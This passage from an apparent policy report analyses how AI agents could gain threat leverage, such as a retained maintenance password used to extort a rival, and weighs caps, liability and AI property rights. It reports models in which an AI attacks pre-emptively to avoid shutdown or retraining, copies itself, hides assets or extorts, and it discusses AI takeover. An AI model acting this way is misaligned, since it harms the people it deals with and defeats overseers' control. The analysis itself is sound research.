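| Copies of itself | A cap on copies, and no way for the model to leave its machines | Copies that the owner chooses to run |
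| Control of critical systems | A second person confirms each major action | People who approve without looking |

Making access expire would remove the threats that are easiest to acquire. If the password that technicians gave agent 1 for maintenance had stopped working when the maintenance ended, agent 1 would have had nothing to threaten with, and nobody would have lost anything useful. Expiry does less against an agent that can break in. Over ten weekly negotiations, a lasting password takes 5 units to get and brings in 150. If agent 2's company changed its passwords every week, agent 1 would have to spend 5 units each time, but it would still gain 100 overall. Expiry would deter it only if each new break-in took more than the 15 units it brought in.

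A spending cap is a weak defence against break-ins because they now cost so little. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's simulated company cost about $50, and a cap low enough to prevent that would also prevent much ordinary work. Caps do more to stop an agent from committing itself to a threat, because an agent that needs a person's approval for large transfers can't put up a deposit on its own to make the threat believable.

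An agent also needs a running machine to carry out a threat after talks fail. If its machines shut down when the negotiation ends, it can't leave a program on them to disable the other company's servers later. Deleting its notes as well would stop it from building a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would also stop it from building one for keeping promises, and most companies want agents that remember their customers.

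A cap on the number of copies of a model gives each copy less reason to learn a skill it could use to make threats, because fewer copies share the investment. If learning to break into a common type of server takes 100 units of resources and only five copies share that, each has to put in 20, more than the 15 units it could gain from one negotiation. Developers earn money by running as many copies as customers will pay for, so they would probably accept a cap only on copies with sensitive access. They would also have to stop a model from copying itself to machines where nobody enforces the cap.

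Companies can also separate duties. The agent that negotiates the schedule doesn't need access to any servers, and the agent that maintains servers doesn't need to know about the negotiation. Neither could then connect the password with the talks unless they managed to exchange messages, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did in July 2026.

### How agents pay and identify themselves

Some payment systems already include limits like these. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has users sign a digital mandate specifying what an agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price. The signature is evidence of what the user authorised, but it doesn't restrict how the agent uses what it buys. A mandate to buy security software for under $200 could let agent 1 buy a tool that finds flaws in agent 2's servers as well as its own.

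Cryptocurrency makes such limits easier to avoid. Whoever has a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money in it, and the network doesn't check whether the key holder is a person. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a system that lets software pay for online services without opening an account with the seller. It uses stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows that of an ordinary currency. Developers can build spending rules into the software that holds the key, and the companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens. But if an agent had a key that its owner didn't know about, it could spend the money in that wallet without a cap.

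With identification, agent 2 would know whose agent it was dealing with. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, shopping agents attach a cryptographic signature to their requests so that shops can tell them from other bots. If a similar signature tied agent 1 to its company, the company couldn't escape a record of shutdowns by deleting the agent and sending a new one under another name. Carrying out a threat would then hurt the company more.

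An agent could have a registered identity and a duty to disclose what access it holds without having any right to own things. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood this way, as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants to solve particular problems, and discusses digital identity as one of the tools. But identification helps only in dealings where the parties insist on it, so it wouldn't help identify an agent that breaks into a server.

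### Who owns and who answers

Idaho passed a law in 2022 to keep AI systems from becoming legal persons, and Utah did the same in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

These measures cover what agents legally own, but an agent's leverage depends on what it controls. Agent 1 could shut down the other company's servers without owning them. Similarly, an agent that runs a business for an owner who signs whatever it proposes has most of the power that ownership would give it.

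Liability rules are more directly relevant to threats. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

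Such rules raise c, the cost of carrying out a threat. Agent 1's company expects to lose 10 units to legal trouble after a shutdown. If a court also made it pay for the 40 units of damage, c would be 50, and threatening would lower agent 1's share even if agent 2 believed the threat. But this liability deters agent 1 only if a court could trace the attack to its company and the company could pay. When a threat succeeds, the servers stay up, so a court has no damage to measure. Agent 2's company would have to prove that it gave up 15 units because of a threat, and that threat may have been only a harmless file left on a server.

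Some legal scholars would hold certain AI systems legally responsible for their own actions. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a fictional legal personhood that would let an AI system sign contracts, own property and appear in court. Legislators could choose which rights and duties it included. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) predicts that agents will use the law in any case, because the jobs people give them will require it. For example, an agent might sue or demand a refund if a supplier didn't deliver data the agent had bought.

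The right to sue also lets an agent impose a loss. Suppose filing a weak lawsuit cost agent 1 2 units because it could write the documents itself, while defending against it would cost agent 2's company 20. If agent 2 believed that agent 1 would file, the threat would be worth 9 units to agent 1. Courts could reduce the threat's value by making the loser pay both sides' costs.

### What an agent without property has to lose

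*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the strongest case against denying AI systems property. Goldstein's account of war between people and AI came up earlier. Their argument concerns AI systems that have some goals people don't share, can reason strategically, and could win a conflict but aren't certain to.

Current law treats an AI system as its owner's property. Salib and Goldstein expect the owner to switch off or retrain a system whose goals only partly match the owner's, even if it is fairly useful, because a system with 40 percent overlap is worth much less than a replacement with 80 percent. The owner gets the benefit of the replacement, but anyone who might help enforce the decision shares the risk that the system fights back. The system can foresee this and has reason to act first.

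They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The AI's payoff comes first.

| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI holds back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Human attacks include shutting the AI down or retraining it. Each side does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000. Penalties for bad behaviour don't help, because the AI already expects to lose everything.

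Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be deleted would be enough. Suppose people could still make the AI work for them, but the right raised its payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowered theirs from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI would obey because attacking would bring it only 1,000, and people would keep exploiting it because leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000. But this depends on the payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could give up at most 999 before they preferred to leave the AI alone, while the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey. The AI might also doubt that people would respect a right that reduced their payoff so much.

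One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But they could make ordinary contracts, such as one exchanging computing time for a vaccine. In the proposal's model, each exchange earns each side 3 units, so after 1,667 exchanges a side has earned 5,001 units, more than it could have got from an attack. Both sides would therefore prefer to keep trading.

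Property and the right to sue support the contracts. An AI that couldn't keep what it earned would have no reason to make a deal. Salib and Goldstein point out that if owners could destroy an AI at will, their offers to it would look more like threats. They give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich Jewish merchants because it could take their wealth by threatening to prosecute them. In this report's terms, an owner's power to delete an AI is threat capacity, and property without legal protection makes its holder a better target.

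### How far the argument goes

The result depends on the trade lasting. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less) and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if every exchange had a one-in-1,000 chance of being the last, the expected total would be 3,000 units however long the two sides planned to trade, so attacking would still be better. Trade is worth more than 5,000 units only if that chance is below one in 1,667. An AI that expected its owner to replace it soon would therefore have little reason to hold back from attacking.

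Trust remains a problem even when trade is worth more. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because if one side attacks, the other does better to attack too. If peaceful trade is worth 5,100 units, each side should attack when it thinks there is more than about a 9 percent chance that the other will. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would show that people intended to cooperate.

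An extension of the model circulated online covers cases where AI and people already depend on each other. With moderate dependence, an AI gets 4,000 from a one-sided attack and 3,500 from peace, so it attacks. With deep dependence, it gets 3,000 from an attack and 4,000 from peace, so peace can last without any new rights. This suggests that dependence may matter more than legal status.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence about people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These cases support the general claim that trade reduces violence, but they involve people, who can't copy themselves or become much stronger within a year.

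The argument also works only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a very capable party can still gain by leaving less valuable work to others. An AI that can do everything better than people might still pay them to maintain its servers while it does more profitable work. Critics answer that an office wouldn't hire a seven-year-old at any wage, because the child would cause more trouble than the work was worth. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could stop being worthwhile if people needed something the AI was short of, such as energy.

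Other critics worry about what the AI would do with its earnings. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would increase the danger if a moderately strong AI used them to become so powerful that it had nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain by trading with them. These critics think this would probably happen. Some add that the AI wouldn't need violence, since it could legally take most of what people own through clever contracts, advertising and lobbying.

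Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, tries to avoid the assumption about human labour. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion, when they could easily win a war against it. His main answer is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, because their own might be seized next. On the podcast AXRP (2026), he said AI systems' rights should include earning wages and holding stocks, land and bonds.

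Assadi accepts that this fails if one AI quickly becomes stronger than everyone else, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they don't need property law. He puts the chance of a sudden acceleration in AI software, which could produce such a dominant AI, at 5 to 10 percent. His argument also applies better to the seizure of everything than to extortion, because trust in property rights will probably survive if agent 1 extracts 15 units a week from one company.

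For the question of threats, the main gap in both arguments is that they consider only AI systems that attack or cooperate. The two agents in the cluster case trade, and can expect 100 units from it every week until the lease ends. They buy passwords anyway, because a threat gets them a larger share of the gains without ending the trade. Trade can therefore remove the reason for a war of elimination without removing the reason to seek leverage.

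### Property as a hostage to good behaviour

Property can still make threats less attractive by giving an agent something to lose. Suppose agent 1 acts for itself, owns nothing and has no owner for a court to pursue. It would lose nothing by carrying out the shutdown, so the threat would be worth 20 units. If it had 30 units in an account that a court would seize after a shutdown, the threat would be worth only (40 − 30)/2, or 5, which is no more than the password costs. With 40 units at risk, the threat would be worth nothing, even if agent 1 could repeat it every week. If the court had only an even chance of proving who was responsible, agent 1 would need twice as much in the account for the same deterrent effect.

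Salib and Goldstein would therefore combine rights with duties. They suggest forbidding AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. AI systems might also have to record how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation may not have done any harm yet.

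For the password, this would mean large fines. The password is worth 145 units over ten weeks, net of its cost. If a regulator had a 10 percent chance of finding it, only a fine above 1,450 units would deter agent 1. But agent 1 couldn't pay that, because it would earn only 650 units in that time even with the password. Barring it from future contracts, much as lawyers are disbarred, might work better. Copies of its weights would also help regulators, but anyone who stole one could use it to rehearse negotiations against the agent or hold it hostage.

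This narrows the disagreement about what agents should hold. A government could let agents keep money in accounts that a court can reach, which gives them a reason to behave, and forbid them lasting passwords to other people's servers, which give them only the power to hurt the owners. Computing capacity and an agent's own weights are harder cases, because the agent needs them for its work but could also use them to run an attack where nobody is watching.

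*Against Coercion* (2026) instead proposes that AI systems should have inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist, partly to protect them from one another. But then every limit on standing computing capacity would violate the agent's rights. The proposal also leaves open how to count agents that can copy themselves, including whether a thousand copies would own a thousand shares of computing power.

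Giving AI systems rights might also make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances rights against one another and allows restrictions that follow a fair procedure, so an AI system could have rights and still be switched off, at least temporarily. A temporary shutdown might stop an attack, but a threat that needs no further action from the system, such as a program already installed on a rival's machine, could continue.

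### Where denial fails

Limiting an agent's assets does little to reduce the threats it can make for a powerful principal, because the capacity to carry them out belongs to the principal. An agent with no money, no password and no computing capacity beyond the current conversation might still say truthfully that its company will cut off a supplier if the talks fail, and an agent that negotiates for a state can refer to the state's army. The limits do stop the agent from adding threats that its principal never intended.

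Principals can also deliberately get around the limits. If the law prevented an agent from holding credentials for more than a day, a company that wanted leverage could have an employee keep the password and give it to the agent before each negotiation. Holding the company liable helps more here, because liability applies wherever the company keeps the password.

An agent might also acquire assets secretly. Salib and Goldstein note that even without legal rights, a reasonably capable AI could gain power by persuading people to help it, making them promises, or copying itself across the internet. A person could hold money for an agent if both profited, even though no court would enforce the arrangement. A total ban on agents owning property may encourage secret holdings, because an agent that can't earn openly has less to lose by earning in secret.

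Competition weakens the limits that companies set for themselves. Suppose human approvals delay a company's agent enough to cost 4 units a week, but without them there is a 20 percent chance each week that the agent will find a password and use it to extract 15 units from another company. Dropping the approvals saves the first company 4 units a week and brings it another 3 on average, at the other company's expense. Only liability, or a partner who refuses to deal with unsupervised agents, gives the first company a reason to keep the approvals.

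The other company has a better incentive. It can decide which accounts outsiders hold on its servers and cancel them all without anyone's agreement. Limits on access are therefore easiest to enforce when the potential target sets them. Such limits don't help a customer whose supplier can stop deliveries.

### Agreements among states

States can't rely on a court to limit one another's destructive AI capabilities, so they would need arms control. An agreement might ban certain automated weapons or keep AI systems away from nuclear launch decisions, but it is difficult to find something that inspectors can measure. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Russian missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Experts built a device that told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads.

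*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers can look inside a neural network for signs of dangerous behaviour, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector could confirm that a power station's controls have no connection to the internet, or that a launch system requires two people to turn keys. But neither check would show what an AI model elsewhere could do, and a government could reconnect the controls after the inspector left.

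Nuclear arms control also had advantages that AI control lacks. Governments built the weapons, production needed large, visible facilities, and the technology changed slowly enough for negotiators to keep up. Private companies lead AI development, the product is digital, and a model may be out of date before a treaty takes effect. Even nuclear agreements can lapse, as New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, did in February 2026.

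Confidence-building measures, which the Cold War powers also used, are a more modest option. They aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without agreed limits. States could tell one another which military systems use AI and how people supervise them. This might prevent a state from misreading a rival's intentions and arming in response. It wouldn't stop a state from arming to get better terms, and such a state might be happy to describe its most frightening systems.

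Somebody would also have to act when a state cheated. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would sabotage the projects of any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, and the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying. Salib and Goldstein suggest a similar deterrent for AI systems, an emergency mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if they attacked people. They think this might hurt AI systems badly while doing people only modest harm.

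Both proposals enforce limits on dangerous capabilities by having somebody else keep dangerous capabilities ready. A state that can sabotage its rivals' data centres could also use that ability to get better terms in a trade dispute, without further preparation. Its rivals would have to decide whether each threat was enforcement or extortion, and they would have reason to build the same ability themselves. An international body could hold the power to sabotage instead, but states would have to trust it not to favour some of them, and the strongest states would have the least reason to agree.
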